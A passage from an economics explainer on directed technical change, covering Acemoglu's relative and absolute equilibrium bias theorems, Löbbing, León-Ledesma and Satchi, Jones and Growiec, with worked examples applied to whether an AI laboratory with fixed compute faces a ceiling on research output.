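In the last row, Z becomes twice as plentiful but ends up 15 per cent more expensive relative to L, because technology more than offsets the extra supply. Acemoglu calls this strong relative bias, and in the example it occurs when σ exceeds 2 + δ. If Z represents skilled workers, their relative wage first falls and then rises above its old level. Strong bias requires inputs that already replace each other easily, because the market-size effect greatly exceeds the price effect only when they do.

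When σ is one, technology does not respond to changes in input supplies. If we multiply both sides of step 2 by A_Z/A_L, the left side becomes the ratio of the two inputs' shares of total cost, and the right side becomes the ratio of research spending on the two technologies. Research spending therefore follows cost shares. With a Cobb-Douglas function, these shares stay constant whatever the supplies, so the research firm has no reason to change how it divides its spending.

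### The general theorem and the growth model

Acemoglu proved in 2007 that the result extends beyond CES output and these particular costs. Output may be any function F(A_Z·Z, A_L·L) that is concave and homothetic, so the ratio of marginal products depends only on the ratio of the two arguments. The cost of technology, C(A_Z, A_L), must be strictly convex and homothetic. Both functions must be twice differentiable.

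The proof follows the same route as the example. If C_Z and C_L are the marginal costs of the two technologies, the best choice satisfies

(w_Z·Z)/(w_L·L) = (A_Z·C_Z)/(A_L·C_L).

Because both functions are homothetic, each side depends only on Z/L and A_Z/A_L. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the same expressions as before, except that σ and δ are now local values that may change with supplies. Weak relative bias therefore holds at every supply of the inputs. Strong relative bias holds wherever the local σ exceeds 2 plus the local δ, so an input's relative demand curve could slope down over one range and up over another.

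In Acemoglu's 2002 growth model, earlier inventions in a line of research make later ones in the same line easier. Relative demand slopes upward if σ exceeds 2 − δ′, where δ′ > 0 measures the strength of these knowledge spillovers. Acemoglu explains that δ′ corresponds to −δ in the single-period example. The signs differ because diminishing returns hold technology back, while spillovers make it easier to move further in a direction it has already taken.

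### From the slope to σ_L

Acemoglu's theorem gives the change in relative price when supplies change, which is the inverse of an elasticity of substitution with the sign reversed. Rearranging the theorem accordingly gives

σ_L = (1 + σδ)/(2 + δ − σ),

and subtracting σ gives

σ_L − σ = (1 − σ)²/(2 + δ − σ).

The gap is never negative when σ is below 2 + δ, which agrees with the Le Chatelier principle. It shrinks towards zero as δ grows, because technology becomes too expensive to redirect.

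| σ | σ_L, δ = 0 | σ_L, δ = 1 | σ_L, δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.55 |
| 2.00 | infinite | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| 3.00 | slopes upward | infinite | 4.00 |

The δ = 0 column is a limiting case that makes sense only if the research budget is fixed. Otherwise, doubling both technologies would double both output and cost, so the research firm would have no best level of spending.

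When δ is zero or above, σ_L never crosses one. Suppose σ is below one and Z becomes more plentiful, so that its share of cost falls. Research spending then shifts towards augmenting L, which partly restores Z's share. If the share recovered fully, research spending would return to its old division, which would not sustain the new technology. The shift in technology must therefore stop before the shares fully recover, so σ_L stays below one. This limit does not apply to the fixed-proportion techniques on the curve K·L = 1, for which σ_L was one, because their menu has a δ of −1.

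This result counts against the idea that a change of methods could remove the ceiling on research effort. On any menu of this kind, a laboratory whose inputs are gross complements now will still have gross complements after it adapts. The gap between the long-run and short-run elasticities is also smallest around σ = 1, and a laboratory that starts at 0.83 would see its elasticity rise by at most about 0.02.

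The ceiling can nevertheless rise by more than the small change in elasticity suggests. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed budget for developing methods that augment compute or labour. Let γ be compute's initial share of cost, and let compute stay fixed while labour grows. Output after the best choice of methods is then itself a CES function, with the exponent ρ_L given by

1/ρ_L = 1/ρ − 1/(1 + δ).

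The ceiling is γ^(1/ρ) with old methods and γ^(1/ρ_L) with new ones, so changing methods multiplies it by (1/γ)^(1/(1+δ)). This is because a share γ of the methods budget initially goes to augmenting compute, and the laboratory moves the whole budget there as labour becomes extremely abundant. Spending on compute-augmenting methods therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/γ.

With γ = 0.5 and δ = 0, the ceiling doubles, from 2 to 4 when σ is 0.5 and from 32 to 64 when σ is 0.83. With δ = 1, it rises by only 41 per cent. So redirecting a fixed budget raises the ceiling, but it cannot turn a low ceiling into a high one unless compute's initial share of cost was small.

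Letting the budget grow with output changes the ceiling but not σ_L. With σ = 0.5, δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a laboratory that pays for new methods out of its output, as in Acemoglu's example, spends eight times as much on them in the limit, and the ceiling rises from 2 to 8 rather than to 2.8. σ_L is 0.60 in both cases because it describes only relative prices, not total spending on technology. A ceiling of 8 also requires that the laboratory can develop methods without much more of the scarce compute. The example assumes this, but experiments may need more compute.

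### Two menus without relative bias

Many technologies do more than augment one input. A new way of organising production, for example, may change how easily inputs replace each other. Acemoglu showed with two counterexamples that when such technologies are available, an increase in the supply of an input can induce technology biased against it.

In the first, the research firm chooses the elasticity of substitution itself. Output is

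Y = (Z^θ + L^θ)^(1/θ),

where θ plays the role of ρ, so that σ = 1/(1 − θ). The relative price of Z is (Z/L)^(θ−1). If Z exceeds L, a lower θ reduces this price, which means that a lower θ is biased against Z. Acemoglu sets Z = 2 and L = 1 and chooses a cost function for which θ = 0.1 is the best technology, so that σ starts at about 1.11. He then calculates that a further increase in Z makes the research firm choose a lower θ.

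Lowering θ makes the economy much more productive, although it also makes substitution harder, which one might expect a firm with plenty of Z to avoid. With one unit of each input, output is 2^(1/θ), which is 4 at θ = 0.5 and 1,024 at θ = 0.1. More Z makes this improvement worth more, so the research firm pays for more of it. This raises the marginal product of both inputs, but that of L rises more.

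The second counterexample has a simpler form. Output is

Y = Zθ + Lθ²,

and the technology θ costs C₀θ²/2, where C₀ is a constant larger than 2L. The best choice is θ = Z/(C₀ − 2L), which rises with Z. The marginal product of Z is θ and that of L is θ², so the relative price of Z is 1/θ. More Z leads to a higher θ, and a higher θ is biased towards L.

With θ fixed, the two inputs in this example are perfect substitutes, so extra Z does not affect the relative price. Once technology has adjusted, doubling Z halves the relative price. The measured response to extra Z is therefore less elastic in the long run than in the short run, which appears to violate the envelope argument behind σ_L ≥ σ.

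The envelope argument, however, compares different ways to produce the same output and assumes the menu is free to use. In the counterexamples, technology is costly, so more Z changes both the input ratio and the research firm's spending. The next table separates the two changes for C₀ = 4. Net output is output minus the cost of technology.

| | Z | L | θ | Spending on technology | Net output | Relative price of Z |
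|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Z doubles | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| More Z and less L, same net output | 2.45 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.22 |

When Z doubles, the economy grows and spending on technology quadruples. This technology favours L, so the relative price of Z falls. In the last row, the economy also has more Z relative to L, but L is reduced to keep net output constant. Spending on technology falls, θ falls with it, and the relative price of Z rises. The envelope argument therefore holds along a curve of constant net output, as it should.

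The same confusion could arise in AI research. If cheap AI labour leads a laboratory to spend far more on new methods, those methods may favour compute just because the best available ones do. The laboratory would produce more research, but the price of compute relative to labour could rise more than it would have with the old methods. Someone who calculated an elasticity from this price change would conclude that substitution had become harder.

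### Scale invariance and technologies of any form

Löbbing (2020), in *Essays on Economic Inequality*, found that relative bias holds for technologies of any form under scale invariance, which means that the chosen technology stays the same when the supplies of all inputs grow in the same proportion. He published the theory as an article, *An Elementary Theory of Directed Technical Change and Wage Inequality*, under the spelling Loebbing (2022).

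Both of Acemoglu's counterexamples violate this condition. In the first, doubling both inputs doubles what the research firm gains from a lower θ but leaves its cost unchanged. In the second, with the starting values in the table, increasing both inputs by 10 per cent raises θ by 22 per cent. If the research firm had a fixed budget, it would choose the same θ at any supply, and technology would no longer move against Z.

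Löbbing's proof adapts the envelope argument to relative prices. Suppose the research firm prefers technology θ before Z/L rises and θ′ afterwards.

1. By scale invariance, one can scale the new supplies up or down without changing the choice of θ′. Scale them until θ yields the same output from the new supplies as from the old. The change then consists of more Z and less L.
2. At the old supplies θ′ yields no more than θ, since the firm preferred θ there. At the new supplies it yields at least as much.
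3. The move from old to new supplies therefore leaves output unchanged under θ and, unless the two technologies are equally good at both points, raises it under θ′.
4. Trading L for Z can be worth more under θ′ only if the marginal product of Z relative to that of L is higher under θ′ somewhere along the way. So if one of the two technologies favours Z at all supplies, it must be θ′.

Step 4 also requires that any two technologies on the menu can be ranked by their bias. With two inputs, Löbbing can drop this condition for small changes in supply. He also points out that his results imply a Le Chatelier principle for relative demand, so with two inputs σ_L is at least σ on any scale-invariant menu, whether or not its technologies are factor-augmenting.

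The theory gives an equally general condition for strong relative bias, based on the long-run isoquants, which allow for technology's adjustment. A rise in an input's relative supply never raises its relative price if these isoquants bow towards the origin everywhere, as ordinary isoquants do, and never lowers it if they bow away from the origin everywhere. In Acemoglu's example with a fixed research budget, the long-run isoquants are straight lines when σ equals 2 + δ and bow away from the origin when σ is higher. Löbbing concludes that strong bias cannot arise from firms merely adopting existing technologies, each for itself, and requires some feature of innovation, such as spillovers between firms or a market where one inventor sells to many.

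Löbbing extends the theorem on weak bias to any number of skill levels. If supply at each level rises or stays constant relative to every lower level, the induced technology raises or leaves unchanged the wage at each level relative to every lower level. The requirement that technologies can be ranked becomes much more demanding, because the more biased technology must increase all of these wage ratios. Löbbing weakens this requirement by comparing wages only at supplies where the new technology would raise output. Strong bias also becomes harder to characterise. With many inputs, isoquants that are not convex to the origin guarantee only that some increase in relative supply leaves at least one wage ratio no lower than before.

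Löbbing developed the theory mainly to study automation, which Acemoglu's 2007 theorem does not cover. A machine that takes over a task replaces workers in that task, so its effect differs from that of multiplying their number. In Löbbing's model, machines and workers of different skill compete for tasks, and machines have an advantage in the simpler ones. When skilled workers become relatively more numerous, firms automate more tasks, which hurts low-skilled workers. If the productivity of machines is fixed, this loss is always smaller than their gain from becoming scarcer. If firms can also invest in better machines, automation and investment reinforce each other, and low-skilled wages may fall both in absolute terms and relative to other workers' wages.

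An AI laboratory resembles this setting more than it resembles Acemoglu's example, because AI workers take over research tasks from people while both compete for a limited supply of compute. With three inputs, the laboratory may well have methods that cannot be ranked. Compared with the old method, a coding tool might raise the marginal product of AI workers relative to that of human researchers but lower it relative to that of compute. A larger supply of AI workers would then not determine which direction the laboratory's methods move.

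## Absolute bias and upward-sloping factor demand, 2007

In both of Acemoglu's counterexamples to relative bias, an increase in Z led to a technology that raised the marginal product of Z but raised that of L even more. In *Equilibrium Bias of Technology*, Acemoglu therefore also asked the simpler question of whether the new technology raises Z's own marginal product, regardless of its effect on L's. He proved a general theorem for this absolute bias. Löbbing later extended the result on relative bias to technologies of any form, but only under scale invariance, which the theorem on absolute bias does not require.

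Relative bias matters for inequality between groups of workers, while absolute bias determines whether a group's own pay rises or falls.

In the 2007 article, the local theorem on absolute bias is Theorem 2, the global one is Theorem 3, and the theorem on upward-sloping demand is Theorem 4. In the 2005 working paper, Acemoglu numbered them 3, 4 and 8.

### The local theorem

Let Z be the supply of one input, with all other inputs fixed. Let θ be a single technology variable and F(Z, θ) be net output, meaning output minus the cost of technology. Someone chooses θ to maximize F. Subscripts stand for derivatives, so F_Z is the extra net output from one more unit of Z. This equals the input's price because the cost of technology does not depend on Z.

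1. At the best choice of θ, F_θ = 0. F_θθ is negative, because net output falls on either side of a peak.
2. If Z rises slightly, θ must change so that F_θ stays at zero. This requires F_Zθ·dZ + F_θθ·dθ = 0, so dθ/dZ = −F_Zθ/F_θθ.
3. The price of Z is F_Z, so a small rise in θ changes that price by F_Zθ per unit.
4. Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 gives the change in price that comes from the new technology: −(F_Zθ)²/F_θθ.

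The square cannot be negative and F_θθ is negative, so the new technology never lowers the price of Z, which is called weak absolute equilibrium bias.

F_Zθ appears twice because it measures both how θ affects the marginal product of Z and how Z affects the gain from raising θ. If a technology raises workers' marginal product, it becomes more worthwhile when there are more workers. If it does their work for them and lowers their marginal product, it becomes less worthwhile, so the economy uses less of it. In both cases, wages end up higher than they would have been with the old technology. The theorem therefore does not determine whether abundant labour encourages or discourages invention. Acemoglu (2009) took up that question in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*

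The proof assumes that θ can vary continuously and that a small change in Z does not make the best θ jump to a distant value, but a jump would not reverse the result. A technology θ′ can overtake θ as Z rises only if, at that point, net output grows at least as fast with Z under θ′ as under θ, which means that Z's marginal product is at least as high. If θ is at the limit of what is possible, it may not change, and then it has no effect on the price. With several technology variables, a matrix replaces F_θθ, but the result has the same sign.

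### Large changes in supply

The local theorem compares prices at the supply for which the technology was chosen. A technology that favours an input at one supply may work against it at another. Acemoglu's example is

F = Z + (Z − Z²/8)θ − C(θ),

where Z lies between 0 and 6 and θ between 0 and 2. The price of Z is 1 + (1 − Z/4)θ, so a higher θ raises the price when Z is below 4 and lowers it when Z is above 4. Acemoglu leaves the cost function general. If it is θ²/2, the best θ is Z − Z²/8, which is 0.875 at Z = 1 and 1.875 at Z = 5.

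| Technology | Price of Z at a supply of 1 | Price of Z at a supply of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.875, best at a supply of 1 | 1.66 | 0.78 |
| θ = 1.875, best at a supply of 5 | 2.41 | 0.53 |

The local theorem holds at every point as the supply of Z rises from 1 to 5. Until the supply reaches 4, θ rises, which favours Z at those supplies. θ then falls from 2 to 1.875, which again favours Z. But θ is still more than twice its original value, and at a supply of 5 a high θ lowers Z's price. The price therefore falls from 1.66 to 0.53, whereas with the old technology it would have fallen only to 0.78.

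A weaker result holds for changes of any size. Averaged over the range from the old supply to the new, the price of Z is at least as high with the new technology as with the old. The old technology yields at least as much net output as the new one at the old supply, and the new technology yields at least as much as the old one at the new supply. Moving from the old supply to the new must therefore add at least as much net output under the new technology. That addition is the sum of Z's marginal products along the way, so the average price is at least as high too. In the example, the average is 1.47 with the new technology and 1.22 with the old. The price at the new supply can still be lower with the new technology, because a higher average doesn't require a higher price at every point.

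To rule this out, Acemoglu assumes increasing differences between the input and the technology: the more Z there is, the more a given increase in θ raises net output. Equivalently, a higher θ raises the marginal product of Z at every supply. More Z then leads to a θ at least as high as before, and at any given supply, the price of Z is at least as high under the new technology as under the old. If there are several technology variables, raising one must also never reduce the gain from raising another. Milgrom and Roberts made a similar assumption to extend the Le Chatelier principle to large price changes.

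The condition has to hold at all supplies between the old and the new, even those that never occur. In the working paper, Acemoglu shows this by allowing only the supplies 1 and 5 in his example. The gain from a higher θ is larger at 5 than at 1, so the condition holds for those two supplies, but the theorem fails because a higher θ stops favouring Z between them. Unlike the local theorem, the global theorem does not require θ to vary continuously, so it covers a choice between a few distinct methods of production. Acemoglu also extends it to several inputs whose supplies rise together, provided a higher θ raises the marginal product of each.

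### When the long-run price rises

Extra supply also has a direct effect on price, F_ZZ, which is zero or negative because each further unit of an input adds no more than the last. Adding the effect of technology gives the slope of the long-run price:

F_ZZ − (F_Zθ)²/F_θθ.

If this is positive, an input becomes more expensive when there is more of it, even though nothing else has changed except technology. Acemoglu calls this strong absolute equilibrium bias. Multiplying through by F_θθ, which is negative, turns the condition into

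F_ZZ·F_θθ < (F_Zθ)².

Under joint concavity, the left side would be at least as large as the right. Joint concavity means returns never increase along any straight path through Z and θ, including paths on which both rise. Net output can have diminishing returns to Z alone and to θ alone but increasing returns to the two together. In that case, the long-run price rises with supply.

For example, let output be θZ^a, with a between zero and one, and let technology cost θ²/2. The best θ is Z^a. The price of Z is aθZ^(a−1), which is proportional to Z^(a−1) while technology is fixed and to Z^(2a−1) once it adjusts. The figures below are for a doubling of Z, as multiples of the starting values.

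| a | θ | Price of Z, technology fixed | Price of Z, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 0.84 | 1.41 |

The new technology offsets part of the fall in Z's price at a = 0.4 and more than offsets it at a = 0.75, where Z ends up 41 per cent more expensive. Strong bias occurs when a(1 − a) < a², which means a > 0.5.

With the best choice of θ, net output is Z^(2a)/2, and the long-run price of Z is the slope of this curve. When a is above 0.5, the curve gets steeper as Z grows. At a = 0.75, doubling Z multiplies net output by 2.83, so the economy has increasing returns to Z once technology adjusts.

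The long-run price of Z rises with supply if a exceeds a threshold that depends on how quickly technology becomes more expensive. If the cost of technology is θ^(1+δ)/(1 + δ), where δ measures curvature as in the factor-augmenting example, the threshold is δ/(1 + δ). It is 0.5 when δ is 1 and 0.75 when δ is 3.

A demand curve may slope down over one range and up over another. In one of Acemoglu's examples, net output is 4√Z + Zθ − θ²/2, where Z is the supply of the factor and θ is technology. The best θ equals Z, and the price of Z is 2/√Z + θ. If Z rises from 1 to 4, the price first falls from 3 to 2, then rises to 5 as technology adjusts. Below Z = 1, the long-run price falls as supply grows. If the condition for strong bias holds at every supply between two points, the price is higher at the second point because the increases along the way add up. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.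 In the example, it fails below Z = 1, yet the price is still higher at Z = 9 (9.67) than at Z = 0.25 (4.25).

Strong absolute bias does not require any relative bias. In the factor-augmenting example with σ = 1 and δ = 1, technology favours neither input relative to the other. If Z receives 60 per cent of income, doubling Z leads the research firm to improve both technologies, and the price of Z rises by 15 per cent. The price of L rises by 130 per cent, so the relative price of Z halves. The threshold for strong relative bias, σ above 2 + δ, therefore does not determine whether an input's own price will rise.

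### Who chooses the technology

Acemoglu describes three economies that differ in who chooses θ. In Economy D (decentralised), each firm chooses its own technology and pays for it. In Economy C (centralised), a public research body chooses one technology, pays for it and gives it to every firm free. The body tries to maximise total net output but does not control how much of each input firms hire. In Economy M, a monopolist develops the technology and sells firms the machines that embody it.

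As in the factor-augmenting example, the monopolist and the public body choose the same technology. This requires firms' demand for machines to have a constant elasticity, so that the monopolist charges the same markup whatever technology it sells. Given the same production function, costs and factor supplies, all three economies have the same θ, so the theorem on weak bias covers them all.

The 2007 article adds a fourth economy, in which several companies each sell a different technology. Each company makes its best choice given what the others do, but their combined choices need not be a maximum of net output. Acemoglu therefore has to assume the equivalent of a negative F_θθ, which he can derive when there is only one decision-maker.

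Strong bias depends much more on who chooses. A firm that picks both its inputs and its technology never buys more of an input because the price has risen. Suppose it chooses Z and θ at a price w, and Z′ and θ′ at a higher price w′. Since it could have made either choice at either price,

F(Z, θ) − wZ ≥ F(Z′, θ′) − wZ′

and

F(Z′, θ′) − w′Z′ ≥ F(Z, θ) − w′Z.

Adding the two inequalities gives (w′ − w)(Z′ − Z) ≤ 0, so Z′ cannot exceed Z. This holds whatever the shape of F and would also apply to an AI laboratory that chooses both its methods and its inputs to maximise profit.

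In Economies C and M, by contrast, firms treat the technology as given when they hire, and the developer treats total supplies as given when it chooses the technology. In the example with a = 0.75 and a supply of 1, the best θ is 1 and the price of Z is 0.75. The table gives net output minus the cost of Z at that price.

| | Z = 1 | Z = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | −0.250 | −0.253 |
| θ = 1.2 | −0.270 | −0.244 |

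Raising either Z or θ alone makes matters worse, so neither the firms nor the developer wants to change anything, but raising both together is an improvement. The equilibrium is thus a saddle point, a peak along each axis with higher ground in a diagonal direction. A single owner choosing both would not stay there. At a price of 0.75, it could move to Z = 4 and θ = 2.83, where the figure is +1, and would want to keep growing after that. Acemoglu's article uses the term "quasi-saddle point" because F itself keeps rising with Z and peaks in that direction only after one subtracts the cost of the input.

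When the supply of Z grows in such an economy, the developer raises θ, which makes Z more productive in every firm. Firms then bid its price above the old level. No firm could cause this alone, because each is too small to affect the developer's choice of technology.

The negative figures in the table show why Economy D cannot work this way. In Economy C, firms produce 1 unit of output and pay 0.75 for Z, which leaves 0.25. The technology costs 0.5, so the public body needs money from elsewhere. A firm in Economy D that paid for both Z and the technology would make a loss at this point. Acemoglu assumes joint concavity in Economy D because a competitive equilibrium might not exist otherwise.

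In the working paper, Acemoglu describes an exception, which the 2007 article repeats in a footnote. Part of each firm's net output is √(Zθ) − θ, and θ can only be 1 or 4. When the supply of Z is 4, firms choose θ = 1 and the price of Z is 0.25. When the supply is just above 9, they choose θ = 4 and the price is about 0.33. The price therefore rises with supply even though firms choose everything themselves.

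This example does not seem to be an equilibrium of Economy D, because it gives all firms the same technology and the same amount of Z. At a price of 0.33, a firm could cut its loss on this part of the business from 1 to 0.25 by going back to θ = 1 and hiring only 2.25 units. If firms can differ, some will use θ = 1 with 4 units of Z and others θ = 4 with 16 units. Both choices are equally profitable at a price of 0.25, so the price stays there at every supply from 4 to 16. Long-run demand is then flat, not upward-sloping. The price would rise only if something outside the firms, such as a common standard, forced them all to use the same technology.

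### Differences from the Le Chatelier principle

Acemoglu describes his theorems as equilibrium versions of the Le Chatelier principle. Samuelson's principle concerns how a firm adjusts the quantity it buys when a price changes, whereas Acemoglu's theorems concern how an input's market price adjusts when its supply changes. As long as long-run demand slopes downward, the two are equivalent for small changes. If technology makes the price fall less for a given rise in supply, the quantity must rise more for a given fall in price. At a = 0.4, a one per cent fall in price is associated with a rise in the quantity of Z of about 1.7 per cent in the short run and 5 per cent in the long run.

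Samuelson's proof and Acemoglu's theorem on weak bias also differ in who optimises. Samuelson's proof requires one decision-maker to choose everything that adjusts. Acemoglu's theorem requires only that θ maximise net output at existing supplies, and the firms that hire Z can be separate from whoever chooses θ. This separation makes strong bias possible. Under the Le Chatelier principle, long-run demand can become flatter but can never slope upward, as it can in Economies C and M.

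An economist who studied only individual firms could therefore miss strong bias. If all firms share a technology that someone else chooses, each will hire fewer workers when wages rise, even in an economy where a larger workforce eventually raises wages.

### How likely is upward-sloping demand?

Acemoglu also concludes that strong bias is not a pathological case. Theorem 5 of the 2007 article covers a single technology variable with a strictly convex cost, so that each further improvement costs more than the last. For any such cost function, some production functions lead to strong bias, and a slight change to one of these functions does not remove it. The more sharply the cost curves upward, the fewer production functions lead to strong bias.

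The main message of Acemoglu's October 2007 lecture, *General Theory of Directed Technical Change*, is that demand curves for inputs will slope upward under "fairly reasonable conditions". This claim is stronger than the article's, and the theorem gives it less support. The theorem establishes that strong bias can survive small changes in the production function, but not that real economies have production functions of this kind. The lecture also notes that some degree of increasing returns is necessary. In the example with output θZ^a, the result depends on whether a exceeds δ/(1 + δ), and theory alone cannot determine either number. At the end of the article, Acemoglu calls an empirical test of the theorems the most important task for future research.

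## When endogenous technology can turn complements into substitutes, 2005 to 2022

Weak relative bias makes σ_L at least as large as σ, but gross complements could still remain complements in the long run. If σ_L stayed at one or above, an AI laboratory with fixed research compute would face no ceiling on research effort. In Acemoglu's factor-augmenting example, complements always stay complements because each further improvement costs more than the last. Other economists have studied technology menus that allow complements to become substitutes, and some have tried to derive the menu from how people find ideas.

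### The condition for passing one

Subtracting one from the formula for σ_L gives

σ_L − 1 = (σ − 1)(1 + δ)/(2 + δ − σ).

This calculation uses Acemoglu's first-order condition, but its most interesting cases fall outside his assumption that δ is positive. In his cost function, a δ below −1 would make better technology cost less than worse technology. A negative δ needs a different interpretation, in which a laboratory has a fixed budget for methods and chooses among the pairs of A_K and A_L it can buy. δ then describes how the trade-off between A_K and A_L changes across those pairs.

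When σ is below one, σ_L stays below one as long as δ is above −1. The table shows what happens at lower values of δ when σ is 0.5.

| δ | σ_L | Long-run relation between the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | gross complements |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | gross complements |
| −1 | 1.00 | Cobb-Douglas |
| −1.25 | 1.50 | gross substitutes |
| −1.5 | infinite | perfect substitutes |
| between −1.5 and −2 | not defined | relative demand slopes upward |

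For any σ below one, σ_L is above one when δ lies between σ − 2 and −1. Relative demand slopes upward when δ lies between −1/σ and σ − 2. When δ is below −1/σ, the first-order condition gives the worst mix of technologies, so the laboratory would choose a mix at one end of the menu.

León-Ledesma and Satchi (2019), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, derive the same formula for σ_L using a different measure of curvature. They also show that δ must be above −1/σ if the firm chooses only its technology, and above σ − 2, a stricter condition, if it also chooses its inputs. Strong relative bias occurs when δ is between these two limits, so it requires separate decision-makers, as strong absolute bias does.

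Knowledge spillovers act like a negative δ, but they could turn complements into substitutes only if δ′, the measure of their strength in Acemoglu's growth model, exceeded one.

### The shape of the menu

The dividing line is at −1 because of how a laboratory weighs one technology against the other. Let s be compute's share of cost. Raising A_K by one per cent increases output by s per cent, and lowering A_L by one per cent reduces it by (1 − s) per cent. The laboratory's best point on the menu is where gaining one per cent more A_K means giving up s/(1 − s) per cent of A_L. León-Ledesma and Satchi use this condition to show that the slope of the menu in logarithms determines each input's long-run share.

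When labour becomes more plentiful and σ is below one, compute's share of cost rises, so the laboratory moves towards a higher A_K. If the rate of exchange between A_K and A_L is the same everywhere on the menu, the laboratory keeps moving until compute's share is back at its old level, which makes σ_L equal to one. If raising A_K means giving up A_L at a rising rate, the laboratory stops earlier and compute's share stays above its old level. σ_L is above one only if the rate falls as A_K rises, in which case the laboratory goes further and compute ends up with a smaller share than it had at the start.

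A simple menu shows what this means in practice:

A_K^(1+δ) + A_L^(1+δ) = 2.

Both technologies start at one. At δ = −1 the equation restricts nothing, and the corresponding menu is A_K·A_L = 1. The next table assumes σ = 0.5, γ = 0.5 and a fixed amount of compute, and it shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

| δ | Upper limit on A_K | Lower limit on A_L | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
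|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 0 | 6.0 | 8 |
| −1 | none | 0 | 32 | none |
| −1.25 | none | 0.0625 | 166 | none |

With the old methods, output would at most double. When δ is −0.5, the laboratory can raise the productivity of its compute at most fourfold, even if it gives up all of labour's productivity, so the ceiling on output also rises fourfold. At δ = −1, A_K can rise without limit, but A_L falls in proportion.

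At δ = −1.25, the laboratory can drive its need for compute towards zero while each unit of labour keeps at least a sixteenth of its original productivity. If δ is the same all along the menu, σ_L can exceed one only when labour's productivity has such a floor. This requirement is demanding because it makes compute dispensable. In the example, eight units of labour and no compute produce as much as one unit of each did at the start.

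On real menus δ may vary, and then a σ_L well above one at today's input ratio doesn't guarantee that there is no ceiling. When σ is below one, methods that make compute at most ten times as effective can raise the ceiling at most tenfold. Removing the ceiling requires that A_K have no upper limit, though A_L may fall towards zero if there is enough extra labour to make up for it.

σ_L can also exceed one without a floor if it gradually approaches one. León-Ledesma and Satchi mention menus for capital and labour where this happens. Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero, but no firm ever gains by doing without labour altogether.

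### Menus from the distribution of ideas

In *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (2005), Charles Jones derived a menu of techniques from the ideas that people happen to find. Each idea is a technique with its own productivity of capital and of labour. Within a technique, one input can hardly replace the other. Firms use whichever known technique best suits their inputs. Jones assumed that the two productivities come from independent Pareto distributions and found that the long-run production function is then Cobb-Douglas.

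Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that an idea's productivity exceeds a is (λ/a)^φ, where λ is the lowest possible value and φ measures how rare high values are. Doubling a divides this chance by 2^φ, however high a already is. If the two productivities are independent, the chance that an idea exceeds both a for labour and b for capital is the product of the two separate chances. The best techniques that people can expect to have found all have the same joint chance, so they lie on the curve

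a^φ_L · b^φ_K = constant.

Raising b by one per cent always requires lowering a by φ_K/φ_L per cent. This constant trade-off is the case of δ = −1. Capital's long-run share is then φ_K/(φ_K + φ_L), whatever the elasticity of substitution within each technique.

A ceiling remains despite this result, because no Pareto-distributed productivity can fall below its minimum. Suppose both minimums and both values of φ are one, and people have found techniques for which a·b is a million. A laboratory starts in the middle of this menu, with both productivities at 1,000, and uses its inputs in fixed proportions. As labour grows with compute fixed, the laboratory trades labour's productivity for compute's, and output rises with the square root of labour. When labour has grown a million-fold, its productivity reaches the minimum, and output stays at 1,000 times its starting level until people find more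 ideas.

Growiec (2011), in *A microfoundation for normalized CES production functions with factor-augmenting technical change*, replaces the Pareto distribution with the Weibull distribution. The chance of exceeding a is then exp(−(a/λ)^α), where α is positive. High productivities become rare much faster. With α = 1, going from λ to 2λ divides the chance by 2.7, going from 2λ to 4λ divides it by 7.4, and going from 4λ to 8λ divides it by 55. The resulting menu is

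(a/λ_a)^α + (b/λ_b)^α = constant,

which is the simple menu above with α = 1 + δ. Growiec assumes that both inputs have the same α and that σ is below one within each technique. The long-run function is then a CES function whose elasticity is higher than σ but still below one. No Weibull distribution can turn complements into substitutes, because a positive α means that δ is above −1.

With other distributions of independent ideas, complements become substitutes only if very good ideas are even less rare than under a Pareto distribution, so that each doubling of productivity reduces the chance of finding an idea at least that good by a smaller factor than the previous doubling did. Each further one per cent increase in A_K is then easier for a laboratory to achieve than the last.

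Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, keeps the Pareto distributions but allows the two productivities to be dependent, linking them through a formula called the Clayton copula. The long-run function can then be Cobb-Douglas or CES. If ideas that use capital well also tend to use labour well, techniques that are good at both are relatively common, so firms have less reason to choose specialised ones and σ_L is below one. By the same calculation, σ_L would exceed one over some range if ideas that save one input tended to waste the other. According to the paper, even very slight changes to Jones's assumptions overturn the Cobb-Douglas result.

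These models describe the choice among known techniques, but research can also add new ones. In Growiec's long-run function, λ_b multiplies capital and λ_a multiplies labour. If this function is applied to a laboratory, research that doubles compute's λ also doubles the ceiling, even though σ_L stays the same. A low σ_L therefore limits what a laboratory can gain from the methods within its reach, but not from discovering better ones.

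Growiec also distinguishes the direction of research from the direction of observed technical change. If research improves the menu for both inputs equally and capital keeps accumulating, firms still choose techniques that raise labour's productivity faster than capital's. Capital's share of income nevertheless falls towards zero, as it would with any fixed elasticity below one.

### Menus and data

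In *The World Technology Frontier* (2006), Caselli and Coleman used cross-country data to study which technologies firms choose. In their model, firms on the frontier can use unskilled labour more efficiently only if they use skilled labour and capital less efficiently, and the best choice depends on how many skilled and unskilled workers a country has. They gave each country its own frontier, because barriers may keep firms from adopting some technologies, and found that poor countries are disproportionately likely to lie inside the world frontier. Technologies in these countries thus differ both because firms have different workers and because they have a worse set of technologies to choose from.

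The study supports the idea that firms face a trade-off between technologies. It does not show whether complements can become substitutes, because skilled and unskilled workers already appear to be gross substitutes, as León-Ledesma and Satchi point out.

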